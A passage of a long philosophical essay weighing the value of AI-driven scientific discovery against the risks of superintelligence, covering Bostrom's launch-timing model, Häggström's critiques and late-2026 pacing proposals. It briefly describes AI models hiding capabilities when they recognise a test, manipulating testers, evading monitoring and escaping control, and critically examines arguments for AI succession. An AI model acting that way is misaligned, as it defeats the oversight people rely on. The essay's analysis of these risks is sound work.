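Thurston made this argument more than thirty years ago, when he was one of the best mathematicians alive at proving theorems and had no competition from machines. This is a reason to doubt that these mathematicians simply value whatever the machines have left for them to do.

Thurston's view doesn't count against AI as such, because a model that wrote clear explanations would serve his aim better than a brilliant person who explained nothing. But it does mean we can't measure the advance by counting theorems.

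### Feeling that one understands

Bad explanations at least make people aware that they don't understand. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett worried about scientists who trust AI too much to notice. They described three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand something deeply when they are relying on a model's ability to predict or explain it.
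- They may think they are exploring every reasonable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test.
- They may think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects the data it learned from and the people who built it.

Messeri and Crockett feared a period in which science would "produce more but understand less". They drew on research about how people think and how scientific communities work, so their paper explains how this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

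The October manuscripts were too hard to read to give anyone a false sense of understanding. That danger may grow as models learn to write well. For example, a biologist who reads a clear paragraph about why a drug works may feel that she understands it, but be unable to say what would happen at twice the dose. One test is to explain the result to people who can interrupt. Moshkovitz used an AI model to work through the proof, but then she had to explain it at a whiteboard to other experts.

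The illusion about hypotheses is already a risk in mathematics. AI companies give their models problems with definite answers, and an outsider who sees hundreds of them solved may conclude that mathematics consists of solving such problems. The mathematician Terence Tao distinguished solving open problems from building theories in a lecture that Marcus recommends in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics*. In a statement that Aaronson reprints, the independent group that advised OpenAI on its release said that mathematicians must also be able to ask their own questions and explore directions that were not chosen to show off a machine.

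### The achievement gap

In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm considered what happens to achievement when machines do more of the work. On their account, how much a person achieves depends on factors such as the value of the result, how much of it the person's own actions produced, and the effort or sacrifice it took. An achievement gap opens when work still produces valuable results but people contribute too little to deserve much credit for them. They present it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

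As a student, the computer scientist Henry Yuen spent a couple of years on a problem called quantum parallel repetition, which led to some of the work he is proudest of. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model solved the problem. Yuen opens *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026) with "Wow" and admits to a complicated mix of feelings. His own achievements still stand, but nobody else can now be the first to solve that problem.

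The gap is narrower when people choose the question and the strategy. *AI and Chiral Fermions* describes an October 2026 physics paper by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist visiting OpenAI. Craig wanted to put part of the theory of the weak nuclear force on a firm mathematical basis by treating space and time as a grid of points. He proposed a way to extend a result from 1998, revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts, and rewrote much of what Astra produced. Astra led the proof, but it would not have worked on that problem in that way without Craig.

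Machines also undermine achievement less in some activities than in others. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still play because they enjoy the contest and nobody can finish chess. A team that rebuilds a game's source code is working toward a goal, and once an AI has reached it, there is little point in spending three years doing it again. In Knutzen's terms, playing chess has perpetuation-value, while rebuilding the code had progress-value, as science does.

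How much should this loss matter to everyone else? In the days after the October release, a group called the Association for Human Mathematics said that mathematicians hadn't asked for the work. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the group also called publishing so many files at once a display of power, not scholarship, and urged a return to science centred on human understanding. Aaronson replied that open problems are there for anyone to solve, and that asking companies to leave them alone would protect some mathematicians' careers without serving the public.

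Aaronson had already accepted the loss of achievement in a talk to students, *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*. He imagines a good future in which AI discovers all new scientific truths and nobody needs him, his students or his colleagues to do it. He agrees that something would be lost. But most people already find meaning in family, friends, food and music, so he suggests that the few who find it in discovery should "just get over" themselves. He says he would accept this future "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives.

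Aaronson is right that achievement belongs mainly to the achievers. A farmer who never expected to prove a theorem loses nothing when a machine proves it first. But his argument is about being needed, and people who are no longer needed for research can still want to understand what it finds. He was also comparing this future with others that AI might bring, including terrible ones, so his willingness to accept it doesn't show that it would be attractive if people could keep doing science themselves. After the October release, he wanted to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, partly because people who understood the new ideas could use them.

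The loss does affect the claim that discovery is a collective purpose. If the last runner in Knutzen's relay finishes on a motorcycle, the team gets there sooner, but most spectators would say it had stopped running the race. A defender can reply that people built the models and trained them on centuries of human writing, which seems a fair claim to some of the credit. And if the discovery is a cure, the people who need it won't care whether a person or a machine found it.

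### Could machines carry on without us?

Some people think that machines could take over the work of discovery entirely. Richard Sutton, who helped found the branch of AI in which machines learn from rewards, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that AI would inevitably succeed humanity. He argued that no single authority acts for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of these machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

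Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur and podcaster, wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. To qualify, it would have to be conscious and keep extending what it can know and do.

If they are right, extinction might not end all later discovery, and the pursuit of knowledge would no longer give such a strong reason to keep humanity alive. As before, *p* is the chance of extinction, and *r* and *q* are the chances that surviving people complete science with and without the technology. Now let *m* be the chance that machines complete science after killing everyone, and *v* the value of their success as a fraction of the value of ours. For someone who cares only about completing science, the gamble helps if

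(1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × *m* × *v* > *q*

Suppose the technology doesn't change people's own chance of success, so that *r* equals *q*. Then the condition becomes

*m* × *v* > *q*

and the risk of extinction has dropped out. If *q* is 80%, *m* is 90% and machine science counts in full, any risk is acceptable and certain extinction would be best of all. If machine science counts for half as much, no risk is acceptable. Someone who wants machines to continue the project but doesn't want to recommend extinction must value something besides completing science, or give *v* a lower value.

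The value of *v* depends on what the machines are like. If Sidgwick or Moore was right that knowledge has little or no value by itself, a completed physics stored in machines that felt nothing would have little or no value either. Faggella avoids this problem by requiring the machines to be conscious, but nobody has a reliable test for machine consciousness. If an AI killed everyone because its builders had lost control of it, they would not have chosen it for its worthiness.

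The machines would also have to keep caring about understanding. An AI might stop studying physics once it had the energy it wanted, and competition between machines might favour those that devoted the fewest resources to curiosity.

In a conversation recorded in 2024, Faggella and Aaronson disagreed about an AI successor's values. According to Aaronson's account in *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Faggella thought an advanced AI's morality would probably be as incomprehensible to us as ours is to a sea snail, and that people should make peace with this. Aaronson doesn't object to machines as such and attacks "meat chauvinism". He thinks that rules such as treating others as you would like them to treat you may be as universal as the fact that 5 is prime. But if the successors' values really were alien, he would find it hard to have any preferences about their future. The snail comparison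 supports him, since a snail has no reason to be glad that humans appeared.

Sutton's argument has a different weakness. Even if succession is inevitable in the long run, that doesn't make it good or give anyone a reason to bring it about sooner. Comparing the machines to children doesn't help much either. Parents are often happy for their children to take over the family business, but few would agree to die early for that, and many legal systems stop murderers from inheriting from their victims.

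The idea of succession also undermines the reason for asking bystanders to share the risk. The farmer was supposed to accept some danger because understanding is humanity's purpose and so partly hers. If machines can fulfill that purpose without humanity, she has no more stake in their physics than in that of distant aliens. A worthy successor might make extinction less bad. But conscious machines that love physics could pursue it just as well with people still alive, so their understanding is no reason to risk anyone's death.

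### What machine discovery strengthens

AI has made forecasts of great advances far more credible than when companies could only promise them. It has also strengthened the case for building AI for its practical benefits, because a cure works even if no doctor can explain it and no scientist deserves credit for it. People who value knowledge for its own sake, whoever discovers it, also have much more to look forward to.

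The argument from achievement is weaker when machines make the discoveries, because their users achieve less as the machines do more of the work. The argument from a shared purpose is also weaker, unless people can still understand the results and have some say in which questions the machines are used to study.

Understanding was the best candidate for final value, and AI could either increase it or produce results faster than people can absorb them. Tao calls the second possibility "proof indigestion". Suppose that machines prove 400 important theorems a month and specialists can understand 40. The backlog then grows by 360 a month. Doubling the machines' output to 800 would not help specialists understand any more theorems, but better explanations could let them understand 80 a month without any increase in output. A more powerful AI might also write those explanations, and Astra did help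 Moshkovitz. But then the argument from understanding supports building machines that explain well, which need not be the most powerful or dangerous ones.

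## Deciding whether and when to build superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

AI can already prove major theorems, so the case for superintelligence depends on what it would add. In October 2025, a group of scientists and public figures backed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on building it until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. More than 70,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Frank Wilczek, one of the physicists who reviewed the dangers of RHIC.

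The demand for scientific consensus puts the burden of proof on the builders, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does. The demand for public support adds a requirement of consent, since people might agree that the machine was safe and still not want it. Companies could in principle meet both conditions, so Kant's objection to one age binding the next has little force here. But the signatories don't specify how small the risk must be. Experts might call a machine safe when they think it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, or they might insist on one in a billion. The statement also mentions the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, but doesn't explicitly count discovery or knowledge as a benefit.

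*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports an American poll the institute released with the statement. In the poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop it first.

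### Thirty-five releases

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, but the driver, unlike the head of the company, asks his passengers first. A new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability.

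Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks some risks are small enough to accept. A one in 10³⁰ chance that an AI model would kill everyone wouldn't bother him. At one in a million, releasing the model would mean 8,000 expected deaths. He takes that figure very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Their disagreement makes little difference to his conclusion, since he puts the current danger from AI well above 10%.

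He also warns that a limit on risk can do little to limit the total risk if companies apply it to each model separately. If the limit is 2%, the figure Aaronson gave for his Faust parameter, and every new model carries exactly that much risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half after 35 releases. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each one could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

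This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. A slightly improved version of a model that has run safely for a year probably adds much less than 2% risk. But a far more capable model might be the first that could escape human control, and the safety record of weaker models is limited evidence about how safe it is. The benefit of a discovery also doesn't recur with each new model. People can learn the true theory of quantum gravity only once, so someone who would accept a 2% risk to learn it can't give the same reason for accepting another 2% for the next model.

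Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it, and that their present tests can't show this. Testers can't try every situation that users will create, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. A model that is dangerously good at persuasion might even manipulate the testers. He compares OpenAI's report on its 2023 model GPT-4 with Konopinski's report on igniting the atmosphere, because both called for more research into a danger that the project had not ruled out. But the physicists were in a better position because they had a deliberately pessimistic calculation, and AI developers have nothing like it.

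Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would block nearly every large engineering project. He wants AI companies to get collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. This would be much fairer than letting companies decide, but if only Americans voted, people in other countries, such as a farmer in Kenya, would still have no say.

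Häggström also asks why company leaders continue when they admit the danger. One of his examples is a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "technology happens because it is possible". Altman was echoing Oppenheimer, who had said that people find deep things in science because it is possible to find them. Häggström replies that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it. The same objection applies to Oppenheimer's "organic necessity".

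### Four ways to survive

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published an exchange about how to estimate the danger. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then ask what could prevent it. They describe four possibilities:

- AI stops improving for technical reasons.
- Governments ban the research.
- Powerful machines have goals that don't lead them to destroy people.
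- People can reliably detect dangerous machines and shut them down.

If each of these four has a 50% chance of saving humanity when the ones above it fail, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 20% chance, the chance of destruction is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Vredenburgh (2025) welcomes this approach in her reply, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, because it divides the possibilities more clearly and so leads to better-justified probabilities. This matters for precaution because Gardiner's case for planning around the worst outcome applies only when nobody has reliable probabilities. But a clearer calculation can still have unreliable inputs. Changing 50% to 20% raises the answer more than sixfold, and we have no earlier superintelligences to check either figure against. The method is more useful for finding where two people disagree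 than for estimating the risk.

The four possibilities also have different consequences for knowledge. If AI stops improving or governments ban it, people survive but miss the discoveries superintelligence would have made. They get both only if the machines have suitable goals or people can control them. Research on those two problems therefore helps discovery as well as safety.

### A dangerous operation

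Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day. In his 2026 model, he asks what would give people now alive the longest and best lives.

Without superintelligence, he gives them an average of 40 more years. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries about 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and at that rate a person could expect to live another 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

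(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking by this measure.

For the general formula, let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The 97% limit depends heavily on the extra centuries of life. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. If people value each year 3% less than the year before, the limit is about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so he tries a version in which extra years gradually lose value. Using a figure from health economics, he values a life twice as long at about 1.67 times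 as much. That lowers the limit only to about 93% without the discount for later years.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, but a launch can also be delayed to make it safer. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while 2.5% of people die each year before launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years. In both cases the risk at launch is still about 19%. The best wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it nearly useless.

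Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then study the real machine and use it to help with the research. He therefore suggests getting to that point quickly and then being ready to pause, often for months or a few years, before putting the machine to full use. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan assumes that the machine is safe to study. If Häggström is right that a persuasive model could manipulate its testers, much of the danger begins during testing, before the machine is in full use.

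### What the model leaves out

Bostrom is open about the limits of this model. He leaves future generations for later work, although they were his reason in 2003 for ranking safety far above speed. He also writes as if someone could simply choose the launch date, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He advises being ready to slow down, but lists ways a pause could go wrong. For example, it might move research to less careful countries, or let computing power build up so that progress is more sudden when it resumes.

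Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that these warnings aren't enough. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this calculation first, since policymakers may act on it before Bostrom publishes the one that includes future people. He also objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but largely ignores what they want. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

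The objection about what people want applies even if only people now alive count, because many of them want humanity to outlast them. Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents'. That may be true of relatives who are all alive, but it doesn't cover someone who wants her family to have descendants in 300 years, or who wants research in physics to continue.

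Bostrom could answer that people's first reaction to a strange question isn't always their considered view. A patient who refuses an operation may change her mind when she learns how ill she is, but a good surgeon who believed this would explain the illness and ask her again.

### Leaving only discovery in the formula

Bostrom's formula can also show how much of the case for speed comes from discovery, although he doesn't use it that way. Suppose that superintelligence would leave lifespans unchanged and improve people's lives only by helping them understand more. Then *m*₁ equals *m*₀, and the limit becomes

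*x* < 1 − *q*₀ ÷ *q*₁

If the new understanding makes life 10% better, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 9.1%. If it makes life 1% better, the limit is about 1%.

A 10% gain is very large. It means that 40 years with the new understanding would be as good as 44 years without it, on average for everyone alive, including people who never read about physics. A 1% gain is equivalent to about five extra months of life.

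The possibility of waiting makes these limits much stricter. In Bostrom's model with safety progress, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

now-or-never limit × *m*₀ ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the limit shrinks to about 19% of its former size. The table applies this to a risk that starts at 20%.

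| What a successful launch brings | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Risk at the best time to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | 97% | 19% | 8 months |
| Lives of the same length, 10% better | 9.1% | 1.7% | 23 years |
| Lives of the same length, 1% better | 1% | 0.2% | 44 years |

About two-thirds of the people now alive would die during a 44-year wait, and the model already includes what they would miss. The case for launching within months therefore depends on superintelligence making lives longer. Without longer lives, the best choice under the model is to wait for decades, even with a 10% gain from understanding.

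The model leaves out any value understanding has beyond what it adds to people's lives, but it also leaves out the later generations whose discoveries a catastrophe would prevent.

### What waiting destroys

If superintelligence would stop most deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths, which could not be undone. The same delay would usually only mean that people learn the laws of nature a year later.

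Some evidence will be lost if nobody collects it soon. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, linguists may never learn how its grammar worked. Mountain glaciers contain old air and dust, and that record disappears as they melt. Linguists can record the remaining speakers now, and scientists can drill the ice and store it somewhere cold. Superintelligence might interpret the recordings better than people can, but it can do that later. This exception is therefore a much stronger reason to collect evidence quickly than to build superintelligence quickly.

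Hurrying can also destroy evidence. In AD 79 the eruption of Vesuvius turned a library of scrolls at Herculaneum into charcoal. Diggers found the scrolls in the 1750s, and people ruined many by trying to open them. In 2023 researchers began to read words inside the unopened scrolls using X-ray scans and machine learning. Waiting does destroy evidence that nobody yet knows how to preserve, such as the memories in a dying person's brain, but such evidence accounts for a small part of what people hope superintelligence would discover.

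Delay also means that some people die without the answers. A physicist who has worked on quantum gravity for forty years would lose something real if the theory arrived a month after she died. The table includes such losses, because people who die waiting never get the better lives. But she would miss one good thing in a life that had others, whereas a failed launch would kill people who had most of their lives ahead of them. Delay also benefits scientists who want to make discoveries themselves. If the machines had arrived later, Henry Yuen's old problem would still be open for a student to solve.

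The most serious exception is a pause that never ends, since a discovery that only superintelligence could make would then be lost for good. Bostrom suggests that the people in charge may usually be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and that their successors may later feel the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single government or international body controlled the decision. A fixed date for reviewing the ban would help, and so would conditions for lifting it that developers could meet.

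### The proposals of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they list faster scientific discovery among the benefits AI already provides, along with new businesses, treatments for disease and stronger national security. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they don't say how much risk a discovery would justify. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If they mean this literally, no discovery could justify giving up that control.

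Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

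OpenAI proposes measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI has now got below 0.8. At these lower scores, models gained powerful new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand that they would. If he is right, a limit on perplexity can't easily block the ability to break into computers while allowing the ability to prove theorems. Such a limit would mean giving up some discoveries, and OpenAI's proposal assigns no value to them.

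On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shared his company's own figures and agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he doubted that this measure could work alone, because it ignores the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his examples:

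| OpenAI model | Prediction score (lower is better) | General ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit on the prediction score would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Kaplan would therefore combine several measures, including tests of whether models can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. His objections are about measurement and control and don't depend on how valuable discoveries are.

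Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law rather than an agreement between companies. Diario TI reports that he would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. He would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a phrase too vague to enforce as a limit. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this passage and complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it.

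The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Discovery might count as a beneficial use, but it is not listed as a separate aim. Lord Hunt, a former minister, had asked Britain to go further and lead an international pause in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He would still allow useful applications of AI to flourish.

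### Narrower routes to knowledge

Specialised AI can make discoveries without having general abilities. DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. Biologists had determined about 200,000 structures in half a century of experiments, and by 2022 AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. It can't make long-term plans or persuade anyone to help it escape. A predicted shape doesn't explain how the protein folds, so biologists still have to supply much of the understanding, but they now have far more structures to work with.

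Specialised systems can be dangerous too. In 2025, biologists in California used a model trained on genomes to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and a similar tool might one day help a terrorist design a virus that infects people. Such tools would still need safeguards against misuse, but they are much less likely than general systems to take control of the world by themselves.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt work toward superintelligence but let people keep using existing AI that is safe. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. The treaty, which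 might last for decades, would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training above 10²².

By one estimate, AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, so its designers wouldn't have needed permission under the treaty. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ and would have been illegal. The treaty would also directly restrict freedom of inquiry by prohibiting some research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would lose some beneficial AI. An exemption for specialised scientific models could keep some of it, if inspectors could tell a large protein model from a general one.

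Supporters of general AI can reply that important ideas often cross from one field to another, and a system trained only on proteins will miss them. Astra, which led the proof in Nathaniel Craig's physics paper, is a general-purpose model. This is a good reason to keep using models like Astra, but a weaker reason to build superintelligence, because people already have Astra and haven't yet absorbed what such models can discover.

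The right comparison is therefore between superintelligence and everything people could learn without it. Suppose that superintelligence would provide enough understanding to make life 10% better, and that safer tools could provide four-fifths of that gain. The choice is then between lives worth 1.08 and lives worth 1.10, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 9.1% to

1 − (1.08 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 1.8%

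If people can also wait while safety research reduces risk by a tenth each year, they should launch only when the risk has fallen to about 0.35%. The four-fifths figure is a guess, but any progress with safer tools lowers the limit.

The argument for building superintelligence soon to extend lives would also be weaker if specialised AI or ordinary medicine slowed ageing first. Bostrom says that people could then reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, so waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. He doesn't expect such a breakthrough soon, partly because clinical trials are slow. But people who want superintelligence mainly to live longer have a strong reason to fund research on ageing in the meantime.
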